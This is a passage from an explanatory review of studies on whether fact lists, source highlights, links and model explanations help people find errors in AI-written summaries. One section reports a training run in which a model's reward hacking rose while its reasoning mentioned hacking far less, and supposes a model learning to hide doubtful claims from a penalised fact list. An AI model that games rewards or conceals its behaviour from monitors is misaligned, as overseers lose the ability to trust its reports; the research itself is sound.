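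Answering subquestions in separate contexts lowered accuracy by 4.2 points compared with step-by-step reasoning. The model scored 79.7% when it had example questions but wrote no reasoning, so factored decomposition kept only about a third of the improvement from reasoning. One reason may be that the model sometimes wrote subquestions that made no sense on their own and then failed to get answers to them. Facts without enough context cause the same problem in summaries. Carefully rewriting subquestions and facts so that they make sense on their own should reduce this problem in both cases.

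We can learn little about fact lists from the study's numbers, because it used one model, built on the same base as Claude 1.3, and only multiple-choice questions. An added mistake also affects a multiple-choice answer less directly than it would affect a summary. A wrong figure for the height of a Great Dane may still leave "no" as the obvious answer. But if a summary includes the vote count, a writer that depends on the list should reproduce nearly every change to that count in the list. Reproducing only a third of such changes would be a poor result for a fact pipeline.

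The researchers acknowledge that they could only infer the model's real reasoning from these tests. They also noticed that the answers to the subquestions sometimes supported more than one option. The model could still choose the right one, but the written steps did not explain how. A fact list leaves a similar gap when it shows what the system selected but not why.

### Summaries built from labelled operations

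A system can record every operation between the source sentences and the summary, as well as the facts it used. The system in *Summarization Programs* (Saha, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) does this with three modules, each a small language model. One compresses a sentence, one paraphrases a sentence, and one fuses two sentences. Another model reads a news article and writes a program for each summary sentence, for example to fuse the article's second and fifth sentences and then compress the result. The modules carry out the program, and the final output becomes the summary sentence.

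Content from the article can enter the summary only through the listed operations, so this design gives the auditor a strong guarantee about how the system produced a sentence. The auditor can inspect each operation's output to find where an error first appeared. However, the program does not show why the model chose those sentences and operations, and the guarantee is useful only if the modules do what their names suggest.

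To check this, Saha and colleagues had two experts examine 107 operations from 20 programs:

| Module | Operations checked | Did its stated job | Produced unsupported content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compression | 28 | 98% | 0% |
| Paraphrase | 25 | 90% | 4% |
| Fusion | 54 | 80% | 20% |

The module names were mostly accurate but incomplete. The paraphrasing module also compressed its sentence in 68% of cases, so an auditor who assumed that paraphrasing preserved every detail would often be wrong. The fusion module sometimes ignored one of the two sentences it was supposed to combine.

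The 20 programs came from a search that started with human-written summaries and looked for operations that would reproduce their wording as closely as possible, not from the model that reads new articles. Each program shows one way the summary could have been derived, but the person who wrote it may have worked quite differently. The check of the modules is still useful because the full system uses the same ones. But at each step the search kept whichever of five outputs overlapped most with the human summary, so the modules may make more errors in ordinary use.

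The system that recorded its operations also produced worse summaries. On ROUGE-2, which measures how many two-word sequences a summary shares with a human-written one, its two versions scored 16.0 and 16.4. BART and PEGASUS, standard models of the time, scored 21.3 and 21.6, about five points more. The system also scored slightly lower on QuestEval, an automatic test of factual consistency, with 56.9 and 56.0 compared with 59.2 and 58.8. Saha and colleagues suggest that errors may build up as one module works on the output of another.

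The limits of the three operations do not seem to be the main cause of the loss. When the search had access to the human summary, it found programs that scored 40.6 on ROUGE-2. That is an unfair comparison with the other systems, but it shows that the modules could produce summaries much closer to the human one if the model chose better programs. A current language model would probably choose better programs and make fewer fusion errors.

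Saha and colleagues also tested whether seeing programs helped people predict the system's steps, with three of the paper's authors as participants. They first guessed the program behind each of the system's summaries of 31 articles. Then they studied the real programs for 10 other articles and repeated the task with the original 31. To score a guess, the researchers ran the guessed program and compared its output with the system's summary.

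The average ROUGE-2 score rose from 62.8 to 66.8, with scores improving for 61% of the examples and falling for 10%. The subjects already knew the system well, which may explain their high starting score. They also saw the same 31 articles twice, and no comparison group repeated the task without studying programs, so some of the gain could come from practice. An ordinary reader might gain more from the programs or find them too technical to use. Predicting the steps is also a different skill from finding errors in a summary.

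The most useful result for fact lists is that combining sentences caused far more errors than shortening or rewording one. A 20% error rate is weak evidence about current models, and the small Llama model discussed earlier did far better when it merged claims. But an auditor with limited time should still start with the summary sentences that draw on several facts, such as the one with the false "because" in the library draft.

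Improving a summary's prose can also make it harder to audit. The system in this study produced each summary sentence separately, so neighbouring sentences sometimes repeated information or did not fit together. Saha and colleagues propose adding a module to make the finished text more coherent. But if the module rewrote all the sentences at once, the auditor could no longer trace each one through its own program. GINGER's rephrasing step causes the same problem.

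### When training changes what the list reveals

All these tests assess a system at one point in time, and further training can change how well its intermediate text explains the output. Ought's warning about readable labels concerned training on the final result alone. A different problem can arise when training rewards or penalises the intermediate text directly. The model may learn to write text that looks acceptable while its behaviour stays the same or gets worse.

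Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), which covers one of the company's language models, includes an example that Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes. To estimate the effect of training on a model's written reasoning, Google analysed a run that had put direct pressure on that reasoning. It looked for reward hacking, which means getting a high score through a shortcut instead of doing the task properly:

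| Measure | Change during training |
|---|---|
| Signs of reward hacking in the solutions | Rose by 26% |
| Words about hacking in the reasoning | Fell by 61% |
| Share of hacks that the reasoning did not mention | Rose from 11.2% to 36.4% |

Someone who monitored only the reasoning would have concluded the problem was shrinking. In a comparable run with the reasoning hidden, the model kept mentioning hacking about as often as before, which suggests the pressure on the reasoning caused the change. The run Google analysed was small and was not part of any production model, so the exact figures may not apply elsewhere.

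An evaluator can check each item in a fact list against the source, but has no comparable original against which to check written reasoning. Training an extractor on correct facts can therefore teach it to extract more accurately. When Yao and colleagues trained with corrected facts, for instance, another system gave better answers based on the extracted facts, which suggests that the facts had become more useful and did not merely look better.

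The danger is greater if one model produces both the list and the summary, and the developer penalises unsupported facts only in the list. The model could then learn to leave a doubtful claim off the list but include it in the summary. This is easy if the model can see the source as well as the facts when it writes the summary, and harder if it sees only the facts. Written reasons for selecting facts, like the answers in SCOPE, would be more vulnerable than the facts themselves, since nobody can check them against the source.

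Pipelines that only prompt an existing model, as FRAME does, avoid this pressure because they involve no further training. A developer who trains on the list should count the claims in the summary that have no matching fact on it, before and after training. If that number rises while the list appears to improve, the list has become a worse guide to the summary.

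## Do people find more errors when they are given facts and evidence?

A lawyer or doctor who receives a summary usually cannot rerun the system that wrote it. They have to compare the summary with the source and decide what to trust. Fact lists, highlights, quotations and explanations could all help, but an aid can help in four different ways:

- People spend less time checking.
- They accept more of the correct statements.
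- They catch more of the wrong ones.
- They notice more of the important content that is missing.

The last two matter most in an audit, and overall accuracy can hide them. If 30 of 100 statements are wrong, a reader who accepts them all is right 70% of the time and finishes quickly, but catches no errors. An aid that makes people more trusting can therefore save time and let more errors through while barely changing overall accuracy.

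### Do people agree on what is an error?

It is hard to count the errors people find if they disagree about what is wrong. Krishna, Bransom and colleagues (2023), in *LONGEVAL*, tested whether people agree more when they judge a summary in small pieces. For each summary, they collected three ratings of the whole text and three sets of judgments on its parts, which were roughly the size of a clause. In the second method, the summary's score was the share of parts that an annotator marked as faithful. The table gives the standard deviation of the annotators' scores on a 100-point scale, so lower numbers mean closer agreement:

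| Source of the summaries | One rating for the whole summary | Separate judgments of small parts |
|---|---|---|
| Science fiction stories | 18.5 | 6.8 |
| Biomedical papers | 11.8 | 7.3 |
| Biomedical papers, with limits on copying | 11.7 | 9.3 |

Annotators agreed more closely every time when they judged small parts, and their average disagreement fell from 14.0 to 7.8. Some of this improvement comes from averaging. If an annotator's mistakes on different parts are independent, averaging n judgments shrinks the random error by a factor of √n, so an average of 25 judgments varies a fifth as much as a single one. The comparison for the stories also involved different annotators, because the ratings of whole summaries came from an earlier project.

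Bishop, Xie and Ananiadou (2023), in *LongDocFACTScore*, seem at first to have found the opposite. Three specialists in each subject judged three sentences from each of 90 summaries of scientific papers. The researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement. Alpha was lower for single sentences than for whole summaries, at 0.54 against 0.70 for papers from the arXiv collection and 0.76 against 0.82 for biomedical papers.

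However, each summary score was the average of the specialists' three sentence judgments, not a rating of the whole summary, so the higher agreement again comes partly from averaging. Krishna and colleagues compared averages of many small judgments with a single overall rating, while Bishop and colleagues compared single judgments with their averages. Both results fit the view that individual judgments are noisy and averaging removes some of the noise.

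An auditor needs to know which statement is wrong, and an average score doesn't show that. Suppose two people check ten facts, and one rejects only fact 3 while the other rejects only fact 7. Both give the summary a score of 90%, but they disagree about which fact is wrong.

Checking only part of a summary has a similar drawback. Krishna and colleagues ranked summaries in nearly the same order using a random half of the judgments as they did using all of them (correlation 0.78 to 0.89). That is a sensible way for a researcher to save work when comparing systems, but a lawyer who checks a random half of the statements in one summary should expect to miss half of its errors.

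### How much a checker needs to know

People checking a summary need to know the source even when the summary has been split into claims. In *FABLES* (Kim, Chang and colleagues, 2024), 14 people checked summaries of 26 recent novels that they had already read for pleasure. GPT-4 split the summaries into 3,158 claims, and the readers judged each claim and quoted evidence from the book. Checking five summaries of one book still took them about 11 hours, at a cost of $40 per summary.

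About half of the unfaithful claims the researchers analysed required indirect reasoning to refute, so a reader could not look up a single sentence that contradicted them. Some of the readers also commented that only the whole book would be adequate evidence for a claim about a theme or the writing style. A fact list with a short quotation beside each fact would be of limited use for claims like these.

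In general comments on each summary, the readers noted missing content in 52% of the summaries by the best model, Claude 3 Opus, and in 65% to 85% of those by the other four. These rates are a poor guide to current systems, because the models wrote the summaries in February 2024 and a summary of about 600 tokens has to leave out most of a novel. But the readers could notice omissions only because they had read the book, and most auditors want a summary because they have not read the source.

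### Highlights and links

Highlighting key facts should make an answer quicker to check, but it can also make a wrong answer look better supported. Nguyen, Bolton and colleagues (2025) tested this in *HoT* with a method called Highlighted Chain of Thought. A language model repeats the question with tags around the important facts, then writes its reasoning with matching tags wherever it uses those facts. The reader sees each fact in the same colour in the question and the reasoning.

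In their experiment, 63 students each judged ten answers to arithmetic and reading questions, with a limit of two minutes per answer. The researchers drew the answers from a pool in which half were wrong. One group saw the highlights, and the other saw the same answers without them:

| Measure | Without highlights | With highlights |
|---|---|---|
| Average time per answer | 62.4 seconds | 47.3 seconds |
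| Correct answers accepted | 78.8% | 84.5% |
| Wrong answers rejected | 72.2% | 54.8% |

Highlights cut checking time by nearly 25% and helped students recognise correct answers, but students missed 45% of the wrong answers with highlights, compared with 28% without them. Individual results varied widely, so the sizes of these effects are uncertain.

Nguyen and colleagues point out that models are usually right, so highlights should still improve overall accuracy in practice. On these figures, that would be true if more than about 75% of the answers were correct. Higher overall accuracy would be of little use to an auditor, whose job is to find the remaining errors.

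A highlight shows that an answer mentions a fact, but not whether the answer uses it correctly. Like citations, highlights would not expose the false "because" in the library draft.

Krishna and colleagues found that highlighting parts of the source had almost no effect on how accurately people judged summaries of stories about 5,000 words long. They inserted errors, such as a wrong name or a negation, into 50 small parts of the summaries and left another 50 unchanged. Annotators then judged the parts with no highlights, with highlights chosen by software, or with highlights the researchers chose by hand. Accuracy was 93% without highlights and 92% with either kind.

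The highlights did save time at the start. On the first five parts of a summary, the median time fell from 116 seconds without highlights to 85 with the software's highlights and 60 with the hand-picked ones. Over the whole task, the times were 41 seconds without highlights, 48 with the software's and 40 with the hand-picked ones, probably because the annotators soon knew the story well enough to find the passages themselves. In a follow-up survey, annotators who had checked model-written summaries reported that highlights were less useful when a statement had no support in the source. They had to search the rest of the text to reject such a statement.

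Links from the summary to its source had a much larger effect in a study of patients' medical notes. *Traceable Text* (Kambhamettu, Flores and Head, 2024) showed readers GPT-4's summary beside the original note. Moving the cursor over a phrase in the summary highlighted the matching passage in the note. Twenty people, mostly members of a patient and family advisory council, answered questions about eight notes, half of them with the links and half without. Four of the summaries contained real hallucinations, and doctors had verified the other four.

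On the summaries with hallucinations, the share of correct answers rose from 12.5% (5 of 40) without links to 70% (28 of 40) with them, and the average time fell from 2.9 minutes to 1.8. On the verified summaries, correct answers rose from 75% to 90%, which could be due to chance. The links made no clear difference to people's confidence, so the readers without links, who got most answers wrong on the summaries with hallucinations, felt about as sure of their answers as the readers with links.

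This is the most encouraging result for evidence links, but the conditions were favourable. Each question directed the reader to a topic on which the summary and the note disagreed, but in ordinary use nobody tells the reader where to look. The notes were also only about 300 words long, although people without links still seem to have relied on the summary instead of reading the notes closely.

Links may have helped here, when highlights did not help with the stories, because the patients knew their source less well. Krishna and colleagues' annotators had professional experience and came to know the source well, so they already caught nearly every error. The patients were reading technical notes about strangers, and the links took them straight to the words that contradicted the summary. Most auditors of long documents probably resemble the patients, since they have not read the source closely.

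GPT-4 matched the summary's phrases to the source after writing them, so the links do not show how it produced the summary. Doctors who reviewed 159 links found that 129 were completely correct, 18 had slight differences in meaning and 12 were wrong. A wrong link can make an unsupported claim look well sourced.

### Source passages and model explanations

A model can also explain in its own words why a statement is right or wrong. This is the quickest kind of help to read and the most dangerous when it is wrong. Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, asked 80 crowdworkers to judge difficult claims, half of them false, with different kinds of help. ChatGPT wrote the explanations from Wikipedia passages and reached the right verdict on 78% of claims. The table gives the workers' accuracy separately for claims on which ChatGPT's ordinary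 explanation was right or wrong:

| Help provided | Explanation right | Explanation wrong |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61% | 49% |
| Ten Wikipedia passages | 79% | 54% |
| An explanation with a verdict | 87% | 35% |
| One explanation for the claim and one against | 73% | 56% |
| Passages and an explanation with a verdict | 87% | 43% |

Overall, people were almost as accurate with passages (73%) as with explanations (74%), but they took 2.5 minutes per claim with passages and 1.0 minute with explanations. When the explanation was wrong, people did worse than those who had no help. Showing them the passages as well did not reliably prevent this, although they took 2.7 minutes per claim, which suggests they read both.

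Showing people arguments for and against the claim reduced this over-reliance, but it also lowered their accuracy when the ordinary explanation was right. Each group had only 16 people, and ChatGPT has improved a lot since 2023. A better model would give fewer wrong explanations, but readers might not be any better at spotting those that remained.

Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) found the same problem in a task closer to checking a fact list. They used a model to extract five details, such as the study's location, the threats to the animal and the main finding, from each of three articles about endangered animals. They then replaced about 30% of the answers with plausible wrong ones. In one article, feeding predators had reduced nest predation from 53% to 22%, but the false answer was a 35% rise in breeding success.

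The researchers divided 162 people into three equal groups. One group could read and search the full article. Another saw the three paragraphs that best matched the answer by keywords, and the last group saw a model's explanation of the answer.

The paper reports overall accuracy and the share of answers that people accepted, which together give an estimate of how many errors they caught. If c is the share of wrong answers that people rejected, then

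accuracy − acceptance = 0.3c − 0.3(1 − c) = 0.6c − 0.3

The correct answers cancel out because accepting one adds equally to both rates. The last two rows of the table are estimates from this calculation:

| Measure | Full article | Three passages | Model explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time per correct judgment | 45.8 seconds | 33.0 seconds | 25.4 seconds |
| Overall accuracy | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
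| Answers accepted | 71.5% | 64.7% | 86.5% |
| Correct answers accepted | about 91% | about 84% | about 98% |
| Wrong answers caught | about 74% | about 81% | about 41% |

The differences in overall accuracy were small enough to be due to chance, but people given explanations caught only about half as many errors as people given passages. They also trusted the original answers more, rating them 5.4 out of 7, compared with 4.3 for people given passages and 4.1 for people given the full article.

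The experiment may exaggerate the danger of explanations. The researchers told people that a different AI would check each answer and explain whether it was correct, but had prompted that model to justify the answer. It sometimes pointed out that an answer was wrong anyway, and the researchers kept those explanations. People might be more careful if they knew that the model was arguing for one side.

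People who saw passages also made mistakes, rejecting about 16% of the correct answers, perhaps because three paragraphs did not always contain enough evidence. Accuracy was similar in all three groups for simple answers, such as a location. But for answers that combined several pieces of information, people with the full article were more accurate than those with explanations, and possibly more accurate than those with passages. Summaries consist largely of such combined statements, so short excerpts may be less helpful for checking them than for checking single facts.

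Irons and colleagues also excluded articles for which people had not opened the help provided, so their results describe people who at least looked at it. But many readers never open the evidence. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) cite earlier studies in which people clicked on source links only 10% to 28% of the time. In their own study, they put two evidence documents in the same window as each claim. Of the 208 participants, 64% opened both documents for every claim, and only three never opened any.

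Each person saw eight claims, each with an AI system's verdict, and chose whether to use the verdict or do more research. Half the verdicts were wrong. People used 73.4% of the correct verdicts and 35.7% of the wrong ones. The group that also saw an explanation of each verdict used 39.5% of the wrong ones, the group that saw an explanation of the system's uncertainty used 32.1%, and the group that saw neither used 35.5%. These differences could easily be due to chance.

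Warren and colleagues suggest that access to evidence kept people from relying too much on the explanations. That is plausible, but every group had the evidence, so the experiment cannot show what would have happened without it. In Si and colleagues' study, a group given both evidence and explanations still did poorly when the explanation was wrong. Choosing to do more research is also easier than identifying an error, and people chose it more than a quarter of the time even when the verdict was correct.

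The explanations made people less likely to read all the evidence. Without an explanation, 83% of people opened every document, compared with 55% and 57% in the two groups with explanations. A fact list could have a similar effect if it looks so complete that readers stop checking the source.

### Atomic claims with evidence on both sides

A fact list can present evidence without a verdict. In *Attribution Gradients*, Kambhamettu, Hwang and colleagues (2026) built an interface that splits a sentence of an AI-written answer into atomic claims and lists excerpts that support or contradict each one. The reader can open an excerpt in the original paper, with a short note on how it relates to the claim. If the excerpt merely cites another paper, the reader can often open the relevant part of that paper too.

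Fifteen graduate and medical students each spent ten minutes examining the evidence for one claim with this interface and ten minutes on another claim with a chatbot that could search the same papers. They then rewrote each claim from memory to fit the evidence. A grader who did not know which tool they had used gave the revised claims an average of 4.00 with the interface and 2.87 with the chatbot. The scores for factual correctness were 4.13 with the interface and 3.07 with the chatbot.

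The students seem to have understood the evidence better, and separating the supporting excerpts from the contradicting ones may have helped. Eight students used both kinds of evidence in a revised claim, and six of those eight did so with the new interface. But the study used only two claims and one grader. It also tested all the features together, so the improvement could have come from the excerpts, the notes or the easy access to papers rather than the atomic claims.

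Rewriting one claim is also different from finding the errors in a whole summary. The researchers had already chosen a claim that needed careful reading, but an auditor has to work out which claims do.

### A list that shows what is missing

All these tools start from something the model has written, so they can point readers to a suspicious statement but not to a missing one. Kambhamettu and colleagues partly addressed this in Traceable Text, where holding down a key highlights every passage of the source that the summary covers, so the reader can look at what remains. They did not test whether this helps people notice omissions. Most of a long source would remain unmarked, and the reader would still have to decide which parts were important.

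Farzi, Dietz and Lewis (2026), in *Supporting Humans in Evaluating AI Summaries of Legal Depositions*, start from the source instead. A deposition is a witness's sworn testimony, given before a trial, and its transcript often runs to hundreds of pages. In their prototype, a language model extracts the key facts, called nuggets, from the transcript and records the page and line numbers that support each one. Another step compares each nugget with a finished summary and marks the nugget as fully present, partly present or missing.

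The prototype supports two tasks. When a lawyer has to choose between two summaries, it shows them side by side and colours the nuggets:

| Type of nugget | Where it appears | How the prototype shows it |
|---|---|---|
| Matched | Both summaries | Green |
| Unique | One summary only | Blue for one summary, yellow for the other |
| Missing | The transcript but neither summary | A list of possible additions |

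Clicking a citation opens the supporting lines of the transcript. When the lawyer has only one summary to correct, the prototype lists the nuggets that the summary misses or only partly covers and marks weakly supported statements, and the lawyer decides what to change.

Of the designs discussed here, this prototype comes closest to using a source fact list as an audit aid. The list covers the source, each fact has a precise citation, and omissions appear as items a person can inspect. The summary does not have to come from the list, so the prototype could check a directly generated summary just as well. For the same reason, it does not show how the model produced the summary.

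The labels could still mislead a busy reader. In one example, a summary mentions a life insurance policy worth $10 million. The transcript supports the amount but does not say it was for life insurance. The prototype correctly marks the citation as insufficient, but also as accurate and covered. A reader who notices those two labels first might accept the statement. A model assigns these labels too, so a wrong label could mislead readers just as a wrong explanation could.

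Extraction errors are a greater concern. If the model misses an important answer on page 180, that answer will not appear among the missing nuggets. The summary may then look complete, and the lawyer has less reason to read page 180.

Farzi and colleagues report no user study, so it is unclear whether lawyers would find more omissions with the prototype or simply finish sooner. The other studies tested different kinds of help:

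| Study | What readers used | Errors caught | Omissions found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nguyen and colleagues | Highlights in the question and answer | Measured | Not measured |
| Krishna and colleagues | Highlights in the source | Measured as part of overall accuracy | Not measured |
| Kambhamettu and colleagues, *Traceable Text* | Links from the summary to the source | Measured through questions about the errors | Not measured |
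| Si and colleagues | Passages and explanations | Measured as accuracy when the explanation was wrong | Not measured |
| Irons and colleagues | The full source, passages or explanations | Measured | Not measured |
| Warren and colleagues | Explanations, with evidence always available | Measured as use of wrong verdicts | Not measured |
| Kambhamettu and colleagues, *Attribution Gradients* | Atomic claims from the answer, with evidence | Not measured | Not measured |

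None of these studies tested whether a list of source facts helps people audit summaries, so the evidence that it does is indirect. Annotators in LONGEVAL and FABLES worked through lists of claims, but the claims came from the summaries. LONGEVAL compared this method with rating whole summaries, but it measured how much annotators agreed, not how many errors they found.

### An experiment that would test the list directly

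A direct test would ask people to find known faults in summaries, with and without a source fact list. Some of the faults should also be in the list, because extraction errors can affect both. With the library item, the combinations could look like this:

| Summary | Fact list | What the comparison would show |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves out the petition | Includes the petition | Whether the list helps people notice an omission |
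| Leaves out the petition | Leaves it out too | Whether the list makes people less likely to search the source |
| States that closure will save £180,000 | Attributes the estimate to Ray | Whether the list helps people catch an error |
| States that closure will save £180,000 | States the same thing | Whether people accept an error because the list repeats it |
| Is correct | Is correct | How often people raise false alarms |

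The experiment needs the second and fourth rows because without them it would test only perfect lists and would almost certainly make the method look better than it is. If having a list helped readers notice facts missing only from the summary but made them less likely to notice facts missing from both, the overall benefit would depend on how often extraction fails.

The sources would have to be much longer than the library item, such as depositions or contracts, and the readers should be people who check such documents at work. One group would get only the source and the summary. A second would also have links from the summary to the source, and a third would have the fact list with citations. A fourth would have the same list with the missing facts already marked, as in the deposition prototype. Comparing the last two groups would show whether people can find omissions using a plain list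 or need a model to point them out.

Everyone should have the same limited time, since people with unlimited time could read the whole source. Specialists should decide which facts are important before they see any list or summary. The researchers should separately report the time people took and the shares of correct statements they accepted, errors they caught and omissions they found.

The experiment would not have to be enormous. Suppose that people find 50% of a certain kind of omission without the list and 65% with it. To have an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about

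7.84 × (0.50 × 0.50 + 0.65 × 0.35) / 0.15² ≈ 166

independent chances to find such an omission. Results from the same person tend to be similar, so the real number would be higher. If each person saw eight of these omissions and the correlation between their results was 0.1, the researchers would need about 36 people per group, or 144 in total. That is fewer than Irons and colleagues recruited, although lawyers would cost far more than crowdworkers.
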